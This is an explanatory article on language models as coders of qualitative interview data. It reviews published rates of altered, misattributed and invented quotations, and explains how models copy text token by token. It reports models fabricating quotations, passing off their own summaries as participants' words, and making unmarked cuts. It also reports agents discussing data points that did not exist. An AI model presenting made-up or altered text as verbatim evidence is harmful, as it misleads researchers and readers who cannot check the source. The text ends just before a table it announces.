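# Invented quotations and wrong codes: language models as coders in qualitative research

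## What does a language model do when it codes text, and what can go wrong?

Qualitative research studies experiences, meanings and social life through non-numerical material such as interviews, focus groups, field notes and documents. A single interview project can produce hundreds of pages of transcript. Researchers commonly work through this material by coding it, which means attaching a short label, called a code, to each passage that bears on their question. They can then collect and compare all the passages on one subject. A coder here is whoever works out what a passage is about and labels it, not a programmer.

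Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do part of this work, and researchers call them coders too. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 health studies that used them, 30 of which were published in 2025. It found that researchers had used models at every stage of the analysis, from first summarizing the transcripts to choosing quotations for the write-up.

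### An invented interview and its codebook

The interview and codebook below are invented to illustrate the terms. In the interview, a researcher asks a patient about the time after a minor operation.

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interviewer | How were the first days at home? |
| 2 | Patient | They told me to ring if the wound got worse. |
| 3 | Patient | I did not trust the nurse to call back. |
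| 4 | Patient | So my sister drove me to the hospital that night. |
| 5 | Interviewer | That sounds like a frightening night. |
| 6 | Patient | Not really. If they had a night line, um, I would ring it. |

The invented codebook has three codes.

| Code | Definition | Include | Exclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTRUST | The patient doubts that staff will do what they should | Doubt about one person or about the clinic | Complaints that express no doubt | "I was sure they would lose my file" |
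| FAMILY HELP | A relative helps with the patient's care | Help that took place | Offers and wishes | "My son changed the dressing" |
| CONTACT | The patient phones the clinic | Calls that took place | Instructions to call; calls the patient only imagines | "I rang them on Monday" |

*LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a codebook as a document of guidelines for assigning codes, often with definitions, instructions and examples. The column of exclusions matters as much as the definitions. A coder who follows the rules above gives DISTRUST to line 3 and FAMILY HELP to line 4. The coder leaves CONTACT empty because no call takes place, although the clinic told the patient to ring and the patient can imagine ringing a night line. The interviewer's lines get no code.

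### Deductive and inductive, small q and Big Q

In deductive coding, the coder applies a codebook that the researchers fixed beforehand. In inductive coding, the coder starts without a list and makes up codes while reading. A coder working this way on the interview above might have come up with "worry at night" or "the sister steps in". Projects often mix the two. Tai, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *An Examination of the Use of Large Language Models to Aid Analysis*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 to apply five codes, including autonomy and persistence, to interviews with scientists. The team had developed those codes inductively from interviews with science-fair participants in another project.

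Reviewers disagree about whether models are better at deductive or inductive coding. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models are more reliable at deductive coding, whereas Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues found the strongest results in inductive work. This is probably partly because the two are often evaluated differently. Deductive coding can be checked passage by passage against a person's labels, while for inductive coding researchers often check whether the model's themes broadly resemble the human ones. A stricter comparison can give quite different results. In one medical-education study that the humanitarian paper cites, only 31% of GPT-4's inductive codes matched human codes, although the researchers judged another 26% to be reasonable alternatives.

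Coding is usually a step towards themes, the broader patterns that a study reports as its findings. Thematic analysis, the most common approach among the 42 health studies, is the general name for methods that build themes from coded material. Braun and Clarke, whose 2006 paper made the approach popular, sort these methods into three clusters in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* (2024). Coding-reliability versions use a structured procedure, aim to show that the coding is accurate, and treat themes as already in the data for the researcher to identify. Reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own version, keeps coding open so that it can change as the researcher's understanding deepens, and the researcher develops themes instead of finding them. Codebook versions combine the structure of coding-reliability versions with many of the values of reflexive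 thematic analysis, and do not treat accuracy of coding as the main test of quality.

The clusters rest on a distinction that Braun and Clarke take from Kidder and Fine. Small q research uses qualitative techniques but aims for objectivity, and treats the researcher's subjectivity as a bias to control. Big Q research treats knowledge as partial and situated, and the researcher's subjectivity as a resource. In small q work, several coders apply the same frame independently, and a statistic measures their agreement. For reflexive work, Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, reject even asking participants to confirm the analysis, because this assumes an outside reference point for judging its accuracy.

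So a code can be clearly wrong only where a codebook defines the codes, as in small q research and, more loosely, in codebook versions of thematic analysis. An invented quotation is an error in both small q and Big Q research. Researchers also disagree about whether models should be used in Big Q analysis at all, but that dispute is not about accuracy.

### Why quotations serve as evidence

Readers of an interview study rarely see the transcripts, which are long and often confidential. They see the researcher's account and selected quotations, which are the only data they get unprocessed. *Providing English and native language quotes in qualitative research* gives the standard reasons for printing quotations: they are evidence that the findings represent what participants experienced, and they let readers see an issue in the participants' own words. This convention has become a reporting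 rule. COREQ, a widely used checklist for qualitative studies, includes whether a paper supplies quotations and identifies who said them. *A Worked Example of Qualitative Descriptive Design* warns, however, that researchers may then add quotations to satisfy the checklist without considering what each one is for.

Some researchers give more than a participant number. *Digital focus groups in healthcare interventions* labels each excerpt with a pseudonym, an identifier and its position in the transcript, which shows where in the data it came from.

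Human authors shorten quotations because spoken language rambles and journals limit words. By convention, they mark a cut with three dots, as *Beyond the default colon* advises, and cut only words that are irrelevant to the meaning. They put square brackets around any word they have altered or inserted. A verbatim quotation matches the source word for word, apart from spacing and punctuation. A marked cut departs from that standard honestly, because the reader knows that something is missing.

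Models have not always marked their changes to quotations when told to. In *Harnessing ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*, Lee, van der Lubbe and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT to tidy a spoken passage for publication, with brackets around every changed word and dots for every omission. ChatGPT-3.5 reworded a substantial part of the passage without brackets. ChatGPT-4.0 missed only one bracket, but the researchers noted that its version had arguably lost the more personal and emotional parts.

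### From transcript to table

Researchers usually put the instructions, the codebook and the transcript into one prompt, the text that a model receives as its input. Chew and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a qualitative coder and gave it the codebook and one document. They asked for one code and a reason when only one code could apply to a document, and ran the prompt once for each code when several could apply. Tai and colleagues gave the model much less: a one-line definition of each of their five codes, a yes-or-no question about whether each was present in the excerpt, and the request "If yes, give us the quote."

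More recent prompts are stricter. The one in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) instructs the model to use each code's inclusion and exclusion criteria, never to invent or rename a code, and to return only valid JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other programs can load as a table. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, gave ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet a focus-group transcript of about 12,000 words and required a verbatim quotation and a segment number for every code. Their human analysts worked under the same rules. For line 3 of the invented interview, a correct record would look like this:

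```
{"line": 3, "speaker": "Patient", "code": "DISTRUST",
 "quote": "I did not trust the nurse to call back"}
```

The record looks like a database entry, but the model generated every character of it. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and the text it has already written. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. No step copies line 3 from the transcript. The quotation is correct when having line 3 in the prompt makes its exact words by far the most likely continuation.

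Because the software usually chooses words with some randomness, the same prompt can produce different tables. Tai and colleagues ran their prompt 160 times on each of three excerpts, logging out and back in between runs. On a vague 76-word excerpt, ChatGPT-3.5 reported persistence in 59% of the runs, while three human coders saw no evidence of it. On another excerpt, two runs both reported persistence but cited different passages as evidence. A researcher who runs the prompt only once cannot see this variation.

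Designers can restrict the model's output. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes a system that holds the model to a fixed schema while it generates, checks the result against the schema afterwards, requires a justification for each code and links every record to its interview segment. A schema can prevent missing fields, and it can prevent unlisted codes if the designer enters the permitted ones. It cannot prevent invented quotations in a free-text field, because any string of words fits. Chew and colleagues treat a model's justifications as an aid to the human reviewer, because nobody knows how far they reflect the way the model arrived at the code.

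Older coding software instead stores the position of a passage that a person selects. REFI-QDA's *Exchange of processed data between qualitative data analysis software packages* (2019), a standard for moving projects between programs such as ATLAS.ti and NVivo, defines a selection in plain text by the positions of its first and last characters, counting from zero. In one of its sample files, a selection in the text of a Diet Coke commercial starts at position 139 and ends at position 195, and a separate entry links it to the code "diet Coke". A stored position can point to the wrong passage, but it cannot introduce a misquotation, because the words stay in the source file.

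The two principles can be combined. *Auto-TA* (2025), a system for coding patients' accounts of a heart condition, gives the model a transcript in which each passage has an identifier, such as P1_S002, and prompts the model to return identifiers with its codes. A program can then use the identifiers to look up the words of each passage. The model may still return the wrong identifier, but a reader who looks it up will find something a patient did say.

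### The kinds of error

Any part of a model's record can be wrong, and so can the totals a researcher adds up from many records. The table sorts the errors and gives an example of each from the invented interview.

| Error | Example | Does a text search settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation: words changed | "I did not trust the nurses to call back" | Yes, no line matches |
| Altered quotation: passages joined | "I did not trust the nurse to call back if the wound got worse" | Yes, no line matches |
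| Invented quotation | "Nobody at the clinic ever listened to me" | Yes, no line matches |
| Misattributed quotation | "a frightening night", credited to the patient | Yes, if the search also checks the speaker |
| Wrong code | CONTACT instead of DISTRUST on line 3 | No |
| Over-coding | CONTACT on lines 2 and 6 | No |
| Under-coding | No FAMILY HELP on line 4 | No |
| Label absent from the codebook | POOR COMMUNICATION on line 3 | Yes, by comparison with the codebook |
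| Skipped passages | No records at all for lines 4 to 6 | It finds the gap, not whether the gap matters |
| Unsupported theme | "Patients have lost faith in nurses" | No |
| Unsupported count | "The patient voices distrust three times" | It can recount the records, not judge them |

Changing "nurse" to "nurses" in a quotation turns a participant's doubt about one person into a judgment of the whole profession, and a reader without the transcript cannot detect the change. Other alterations do less harm. Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, compared GPT-4o with human analysts on interviews with healthcare workers and found that the model had removed filler words from a few excerpts without marking the cuts, as a human editor would have done. When the researchers gave the model access to Braun and Clarke's method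 as background, more than a quarter of its excerpts were interpretive summaries, although the task called for the participant's words.

A joined quotation can mislead even when every word in it is genuine. In the example, the patient did say "if the wound got worse", but one line earlier, about when to ring. The joined sentence makes the nurse's reliability depend on the wound getting worse, which the patient never said.

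Researchers distinguish altered from invented quotations in different ways. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, which compares Microsoft's Copilot with published human analyses, counts a quotation as modified if some words differ but the message is unchanged, and as fabricated if all or part of it does not exist in the data. The "nurses" sentence fits neither definition well, since nearly all of it exists but its message has changed. It is simpler to call a quotation altered if it has a recognisable source passage and invented if it does not, and then to ask how much any alteration matters. Models do invent quotations. Of the five studies in Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues' review that looked at models extracting quotations, four reported fabricated, paraphrased or wrongly attributed ones. In rare cases, models also invent the data itself. In the conversations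 between model agents analysed in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025), two agents discussed data points that did not exist.

Misattribution often means coding the interviewer's words as if the participant had said them. In the example, the phrase "a frightening night" is in the transcript, but the interviewer said it and the patient replied "Not really". Lee and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3.5 coded an interview question, while ChatGPT-4.0 did not code the interviewer's speech. Newer models have still made this error. When Hill and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet in October 2025, both coded some of the researchers' speech, although the transcript labelled it clearly and the rules forbade coding it.

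A model can also assign the wrong code. CONTACT on line 3 is the kind of error a shared word can cause, since the line mentions a call. CONTACT on line 6 treats something the patient would do as something the patient did. The humanitarian paper lists this confusion of hypothetical with experienced events among the failures that auditors of deductive coding have found, along with over-reading tone and losing a meaning that runs across several segments. Models sometimes over-code even when the codebook rules a case out. For *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one of the researchers checked 60 random passages per code that a model had marked as positive. One recurrent error was to violate the code's definition, often an explicit exclusion, such as a clause against coding a mentor's view that the speaker only mentions.

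Under-coding is harder to see because it leaves no record to inspect, and people do it too. In Hill and colleagues' study, the models found about 30% of the code assignments that an expert panel had agreed on, and two human analysts who worked without seeing the models' output found about 34%. A skipped passage looks the same as a missed code in the finished table, but the model may have produced nothing for a whole stretch of text. Lee and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT-3.5 assigned fewer codes as the transcript went on, until an answer that covered several topics received one code. Parkington and colleagues found that 190 of the 428 excerpts chosen by human researchers were missed by both versions of GPT-4o. Some of these omissions may reflect differences in taste about what to select, but at 44% of the total, it is very unlikely that all of them do.

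Models sometimes use labels that aren't in the codebook, even when they have been given it. In four of the agents' conversations, a model proposed a new category, in one case for a tutor checking a pupil's understanding. This might be useful as an inductive suggestion, but in deductive coding it makes the count unreliable because no one has looked for the new code in the rest of the data.

Themes and counts are subject to all of these faults and add their own. A quotation about one nurse cannot support a theme about patients in general, even if the quotation is accurate. Counts depend on where one mention ends and the next begins, which codebooks often leave open. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) reports a test in which a model looked for mentions of ethics review boards in published interviews about research data. The model found the code in 21 transcripts, and the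 original codebook listed 22. But the model counted 43 or 44 separate mentions where the codebook listed 33, although it had fewer transcripts to work on, and neither total is clearly the right one.

### What a search can settle and what needs a reader

A program can compare each quotation with the transcript, each speaker with the speaker column and each label with the codebook, and it will give the same answer every time. However, a quotation can pass these checks and still mislead. For example, "I would ring it" appears verbatim in line 6, but it is misleading if a researcher quotes it without the condition that comes before it.

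Some published error rates don't separate these two kinds of error. Hill and colleagues checked by hand whether each quotation matched the transcript and whether it supported the code, and they counted a failure on either check as a "hallucination". A program could have done the first check in seconds, but the second needs someone who understands the code, and two such people may disagree.

People also disagree about what kind of mistake a model has made. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) describes Muse, a coding assistant. Muse's developers drew a random sample of the model's errors, which two experienced qualitative researchers independently sorted into types. In the first round they agreed on an average of 68.2% of the decisions, with a mean kappa of 0.11, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. They then resolved their differences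 together.

Two careful readers can code line 4 of the invented interview differently. FAMILY HELP clearly fits. But the patient says "So my sister drove me", and the "so" ties the drive to the doubt about the nurse in the line before. A coder who reads the line in context may therefore add DISTRUST, while one who keeps to the words of the line would not. The codebook has no rule on whether a code may rest on a neighbouring line. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) builds an audit around such cases. It separates model mistakes, codebook defects, ambiguous or inconsistent human labels, and judgements that the codebook never specified, and it allows a revision only where the codebook has a repairable defect. A rule that codes may draw on the preceding line would probably resolve line 4 for both people and models.

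## How often are quotations altered or invented?

Published rates of invented quotations range from zero to more than half of a model's quotations. Researchers used different models, gave them different amounts of text and counted different things as errors, so a rate means little without those details.

### Copilot and five published datasets

The highest rate comes from *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, which Tanisha Jowsey and colleagues at Bond University in Australia published in September 2025. They looked for health studies from before ChatGPT's release whose researchers had published both a thematic analysis and the data behind it, and found five. Four drew on interviews, and their subjects were an Indian health programme for adolescents during the pandemic, parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, health policy after Brexit,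 and older workers in health care. The fifth analysed documents on disputes over nutrition labels at the World Trade Organization.

The UK Data Service, where the team found four of the studies, allowed them to use only closed systems, which do not train on what users upload, so they chose Microsoft Copilot. In September 2024 they uploaded each dataset with one long prompt. It told Copilot to familiarise itself with the data, code it, group the codes into themes, refine the themes and document the process. It also asked for four to eight themes, the number of participants behind each and supporting quotations, all within 800 words. The prompt did not ask for the participants' exact words. The team ran it three times per dataset but appraised only the first output, so the study does not measure how much the error rate varies between runs.

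Two researchers appraised each output independently. They searched the dataset for every quotation, first whole and then by key words and runs of three consecutive words. If they found no partial or similar sentence, they called the quotation fabricated.

On average across the five outputs, 36.0% of Copilot's quotations were correct, 6.5% were modified and 57.5% were fabricated. These percentages are based on few quotations. The average counts per output that Jowsey and colleagues give add up to only 58: 22 correct, 3 modified and 33 fabricated. Fourteen of the 22 correct quotations came from one output, on older health workers, which contained no errors. In the other four outputs, only 8 of 44 quotations were correct and 33 were fabricated.

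The results vary so much that the standard deviations are very large, and one passage in the article reports them as rates. According to that passage, Copilot modified 9.3% and fabricated 44.5% of its quotations, and the human researchers modified 11.2% and potentially fabricated 20.5%, but all four numbers are standard deviations. Anyone who cites them as rates will understate Copilot's rate of fabrication by 13 percentage points and overstate the human rate by almost 6. The supplementary material also had errors. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, replaced two supplementary tables and a figure less than three months after publication. The notice does not describe the errors or mention the rates in the article itself.

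In one of the article's examples, from the output on nutrition labels, Copilot shortened a sentence about food labelling in New Zealand and changed a few of its words. The team counted the quotation as modified. The original researchers had considered that sentence minor and had not highlighted it in their analysis. In the output on Brexit, Copilot presented a sentence beginning "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue" as a quotation, but the team could not find any statements that it might have come from. It reads more like a line from a report than something said in an interview. Copilot may have written a summary and put quotation marks around it, much as GPT-4o returned interpretive summaries instead of excerpts in Parkington and colleagues' study.

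Copilot also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of each dataset, although some datasets were more than 150 pages long. Even accurate quotations could therefore represent only the first one or two participants.

### How accurate are quotations in human papers?

Jowsey and colleagues ran the same search on the quotations in the five published papers. On average, 79.1% were correct, 6.2% were modified and 14.8% were, in their words, potentially fabricated. Taken at face value, the last figure would mean that about one in seven quotations in a peer-reviewed paper has no source.

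The figure is probably too high. For their paper on older health workers, Merkel and colleagues conducted 54 interviews but deposited only 15. The team checking the quotations could not find any that came from the other 39, and recorded them as potentially fabricated. The team acknowledges that these quotations may well be genuine, which would make the human papers considerably more accurate than the average suggests.

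The article names only two papers with quotations that the team could not trace, one by Merkel and one by Arora and colleagues on the Indian health programme. If there were no others, the published mean and standard deviation imply that roughly a third to two fifths of the quotations in each paper were untraceable. In that case, counting all of Merkel's quotations as genuine would lower the human average from 14.8% to about 7 or 8%.

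The remaining cases are harder to explain, because the repository holds Arora and colleagues' full dataset. One of their untraceable quotations describes outreach visits to five or six schools a month, which the pandemic had stopped. Jowsey and colleagues suggest that it may combine several statements, but they could not find any that it might have come from. They wrote to both sets of authors and received no reply. They counted another quotation, about advice on avoiding infection, as modified, although the published version adds advice to clean used masks that does not appear in the deposited transcript.

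In Dunn and colleagues' paper on parents with borderline traits, the search found 57 verbatim quotations, 3 modified ones and none without a source. This is the better benchmark for careful human work, although it is only one paper. It suggests that human authors with a complete dataset alter a few percent of quotations and rarely, if ever, invent one.

### One dataset again, one interview at a time

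Copilot did especially badly on the Dunn dataset. Of the eight quotations in its output, one was modified and seven were fabricated. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, chose the same dataset to test whether the errors came from the model or from the way Jowsey and colleagues had used it.

De Paoli had three objections to their design. They uploaded more than twenty interviews at once, although earlier work had shown that models handle large inputs badly. They asked for every step of a thematic analysis in a single prompt, and they judged the output without first using it to revise the prompt.

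De Paoli ran the new analysis in December 2025, using GPT-4o through its programming interface. The model coded each interview separately from a short prompt, with the randomness setting at zero. It then compared the lists of codes in pairs to merge duplicates, and grouped the remaining codes into themes. Across the interviews with parents and practitioners, it produced 273 codes before merging, each with a quotation.

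De Paoli sampled 21 of the 273 quotations and found all of them in the transcripts, four in shortened form. Twenty of the 273 matched quotations that Dunn and colleagues had printed in their paper. On the same interviews, Copilot had invented seven of eight quotations, while GPT-4o had invented none of the 21 sampled. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the difference is much less clear, because the model, the amount of text per prompt, the number of tasks per prompt and the randomness setting all changed at once. De Paoli's result shows that Copilot's rate on these interviews does not apply to language models in general, but it does not show that splitting up the data helped. Testing that would require running one model on the same interviews both together and separately, and checking every quotation in both conditions.

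A sample of 21 could also have missed a fair number of invented quotations. If about 35 of the 273 quotations (13%) had been invented, a random sample of that size would still have contained none of them about one time in twenty. De Paoli does not explain how the sample was chosen. Checking all 273 would have removed this uncertainty, and a text search could have done most of the checking.

De Paoli compares the four shortened quotations to the ellipses that authors use to tighten a quotation, and prints one as an example. In the transcript, a practitioner says that parents are expected to attend group therapy but "there's never any childcare or school holidays or whatever". A few words later, the practitioner calls this "a basic" that the service needs to be able to provide. GPT-4o's version omits the 14 words between "childcare" and "we need to be able to provide", with no dots or brackets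 to mark the gap. The result is slightly garbled, because "a basic" is gone and childcare has become the thing to provide.

The shortened quotation keeps the practitioner's point, so Jowsey and colleagues would probably have counted it as modified. It is altered because the model joined two passages without marking the cut. De Paoli notes that the transcript itself contained dots, which may have prompted the model to shorten the passage, and that Dunn and colleagues had also trimmed it for their paper. Both points are reasonable, but if all four shortened quotations resemble the printed one, 17 of the 21 quotations (81%) are verbatim and 4 are altered. With only 21 quotations, the true rate of alteration could lie between about 5% and 42%.

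### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Hill and colleagues reported rates for newer models. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts that turns ChatGPT into a coding tool, on a single transcript of a two-hour focus group with seven participants. During inductive coding, the three tools returned 168 segments as evidence for their codes.

| Tool | Segments | Exact match | Partial match | No match | Researcher's speech |
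|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 34 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| QualiGPT | 55 | 45 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Hill and colleagues calculate three error rates from these counts, each an average over the three tools. The strict rate, 1.2%, covers only the segments with no match. Adding the segments in which a tool had coded a researcher's words raises it to 8.6%, and adding the partial matches raises it to 12.4%. The highest rate is about ten times the lowest, so quoting one without saying which errors it includes could mislead readers.

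None of the three rates measures exactly how often quotations were invented. A match required the words to be in the transcript and to support the code, so a genuine quotation under an unsuitable code could fail. Hill and colleagues attributed most partial matches to differences of interpretation. At most two of the 168 segments were invented, both by QualiGPT. The tools quoted the wrong speaker much more often, 14 times in all.

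The evidence is still thin. It comes from one discussion, about the use of AI in health care, and Hill and colleagues suspect that such a widely discussed subject is easier for models than most. Claude 4 Sonnet had no inventions in 79 segments, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. ChatGPT-5 had none in 34 segments, which is compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

A comparison of several models on the same material gave much less reassuring results. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, wanted to turn conversations between parents and teachers into education plans for children with special needs. For each plan, the model had to list the parent's concerns, each with a quotation. A program then checked whether each quotation appeared in the transcript character for character,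 ignoring spaces.

| Model | Quotations found verbatim | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

Punctuation explains part of the gap. When the program ignored it, the match rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini both rose to 59.4%, so about two in five quotations still differed in wording from the transcript. This is more striking because GPT-5.4 had written the transcripts, which were ten short synthetic interviews in Traditional Chinese.

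The rest of the quotations from GPT-5.4 and Gemini were not necessarily invented, because the program looked only for exact matches and could not tell a light paraphrase from an invention. Some evidence suggests that paraphrase was more common. For the main concern in each interview, Chen and Ou also measured how close the model's quotation was in meaning to the one that special-education teachers had approved. Gemini scored among the best on this measure despite its low verbatim rate.

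The instruction probably caused much of the misquoting. The models were told to draw concerns from the parent's own words, but they were not told that quotations had to be exact copies. Chen and Ou therefore treat the rates as a sign of how each model interpreted the instruction. DeepSeek and Llama mostly copied, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini often rephrased. Better plans did not necessarily contain more accurate quotations. GPT-5.4 misquoted more than half the time, although its plans were the closest of the four models' to the teachers' versions in meaning.

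Models can also be trained to quote exactly. Chen and Ou started with Breeze-7B, a model small enough to run on a school's own computer, which copied only 7 of 28 quotations exactly. They then trained it further on 582 example plans that by convention quoted the parent verbatim. Under the same settings, the retrained model copied 17 of 21 exactly. On 55 more synthetic interviews, its best version copied 107 of 120 exactly, or 89%. The teachers' own annotations for the ten test interviews contained 17 quotations, all verbatim.

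These figures may not apply to real interviews. Real transcripts are usually much longer and full of false starts and repetitions, so a model has more to tidy up. Researchers who ask for verbatim quotations should get more accurate ones than the table shows, but Chen and Ou did not test that instruction.

### Problems reported without a rate

Many studies mention bad quotations without counting them. In an early example, Wachinger, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts, Pearls, Imperfections*, gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, a 58-minute interview about AI in medicine and asked for "example verbatim quotes" for each theme. ChatGPT often edited the participant's words without marking the change, and it invented two quotations. The invented quotations fit the general sense of what the participant had said, so someone who remembered the interview but did not check the transcript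 could easily have accepted them. ChatGPT also made up its own continuation of the conversation while the researchers were still loading the interview in parts.

Small models that researchers run on their own machines, often to keep confidential transcripts off a company's servers, can have the same problem. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues describe a study in which one of them, Mistral-7B, fabricated quotations and missed irony. The researchers had to check so much that the model increased their workload.

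*Evaluation of large language models within GenAI in qualitative research* (2025) compared analyses by GPT-4o and by people of transcripts from rural western Kenya, on how the pandemic had affected the sexual and reproductive health of girls and young women. GPT-4o's errors in quotations ranged from a single changed word to cuts and combinations of passages that altered the meaning. The researchers call all of these hallucinations, a word that many readers would take to mean outright invention. GPT-4o invented no quotations in De Paoli's sample, and the two results are easier to reconcile when altered quotations are counted separately from invented ones.

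Some researchers check too few quotations to learn much. For *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data*, Dhanoa, Lee and colleagues (2026) merged 23 interviews with medical residents and teaching staff into one document, because Copilot accepted only one file per chat. They then made about five random checks that Copilot's quotations came from the right participants. Even if all five were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 45%. They had reason to check more, because Copilot gave different participant numbers and frequency counts on different occasions from the same prompts and data.

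Beck, Cucinella and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts*, were more careful. They also used Copilot, by then running GPT-5.5, to analyse group discussions between stroke patients and designers of rehabilitation devices. They gave it one transcript at a time and asked for verbatim quotations and the part of the transcript each came from. The prompt allowed at most 15 quotations per transcript, or 75 in all, and the team checked every one against its source. These checks could have shown how often a current model alters or invents quotations, but the paper does not report whether any quotations failed.

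Even a quotation that matches their transcripts verbatim is a machine translation of what the patient said. The discussions were in Spanish, and the team used one program to transcribe them and another to translate them into English. A Spanish-speaking researcher checked the translation for one of the five groups.

### What the rates mean for a study

When researchers gave a recent model one transcript at a time and asked for exact quotations, it rarely invented any. The best available figure is Hill and colleagues' strict rate of 1.2%, which comes from a single focus group and may include genuine quotations under the wrong code. De Paoli's sample is consistent with that rate but too small to confirm it. Alterations are more common, at 19% in De Paoli's sample and around 40% for two of the models in Chen and Ou's study, whose prompt did not ask for exact copies.

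Even a low error rate matters when a study uses many quotations. At 1.2%, a paper with 30 unchecked quotations has about a 30% chance of containing at least one bad one, assuming the errors are independent. A set of 273 coded passages would contain about three. At Copilot's 2024 error rate, most of the quotations in the paper would be false.

All rates in the table are per quotation. Developers have since released successors to most of these models, and the older results are weak evidence of how the newer models perform.

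| Study | Model and design | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jowsey and colleagues | Copilot, September 2024; whole dataset and all steps in one prompt; five datasets | Correct; modified (same message); fabricated (no similar sentence found) | 36.0% correct, 6.5% modified, 57.5% fabricated |
| Jowsey and colleagues | Human authors of the five published papers | Same | 79.1% correct, 6.2% modified, 14.8% potentially fabricated (probably too high) |
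| De Paoli | GPT-4o, December 2025; one interview at a time, separate steps; one of the five datasets | Found in the transcript, with shortened quotations accepted | 21 of 21 found, 4 of them shortened |
| Hill and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, October 2025; one focus group, verbatim quotations required | Strict: words absent or not supporting the code | 1.2% |
| Hill and colleagues | Same | Broad: also partial matches and researchers' speech | 12.4% |
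| Chen and Ou | DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick; ten short synthetic interviews, exact copying not requested | Exact match, ignoring spaces | 95.0% and 94.4% verbatim |
| Chen and Ou | GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview; same interviews and instruction | Same | 46.9% and 40.6% verbatim (both 59.4% if punctuation is ignored) |

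## Why does a model produce a quotation that nobody said?

A model generates a quotation token by token instead of pasting it in. To quote a participant exactly, it has to pick the participant's next word every time, even though other words often fit nearly as well.

### How copying works inside a model

Models practise repeating text a lot during training. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus had already appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. To predict such repeats, models develop induction heads, which are components that find an earlier place where the text resembled what the model has just written and favour whatever came next there. If a model quoting line 3 of the invented interview has written "I did not trust the", an induction head can find the same words in the transcript and raise the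 score of "nurse".

Other parts of the model raise the scores of words that usually follow such a passage, perhaps "nurses" or "doctors". The model combines these influences into one score for each possible next token, called a logit. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) define the source margin as the correct token's score minus that of its strongest rival. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is 1, a margin of Δ makes the correct token e^Δ times as likely as its rival. If "nurse" leads "nurses" by 4, it is about 55 times as likely. If it leads by 0.2 and the choice is between these two words, the model will write "nurses" about 45% of the time.

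At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring word. This makes the output more stable, but the model still miscopies wherever a wrong word scores slightly higher than the right one. Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests at 0 and still found many errors. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, most correctly copied tokens led by a large margin, and the errors clustered where the margin was close to zero. In one case, a model copying a long random key changed a single capital P to a lower-case p but copied everything around it correctly.

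A longer quotation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model copied each word correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would reproduce all nine words of line 3 about 91% of the time, but a 40-word quotation only about 67% of the time. The model also has to stop in the right place. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models sometimes continued past the end of the passage, and one stopped at the first full stop in a laboratory procedure and left out the next sentence.

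Joined quotations may arise when an induction head matches the wrong place. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, argue that models copy mainly by matching nearby wording and do not keep track of their position in the source. In the invented interview, a model that has written "I did not trust the nurse to call" might match "to call" with "to ring" in line 2 and continue with "if the wound got worse".

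To test the effect of repetition, Wen and colleagues made strings of 1,000 tokens by repeating a short block, and then changed some of the tokens at random. Three leading models copied the strings less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were left unchanged, even though every string was the same length. However, these strings were designed to be confusing, and ordinary prose is easier to copy. The models tested in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) copied passages from new research papers perfectly, but made errors in randomized filler text. Sometimes they inserted words that led to a long chain of further errors. Interviews are probably somewhere in between in difficulty, because speakers repeat themselves but what they say makes sense.

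Generating text word by word does not by itself cause errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that people also speak one word at a time. The table lists the main reasons a model might favour a word that is not in the source.

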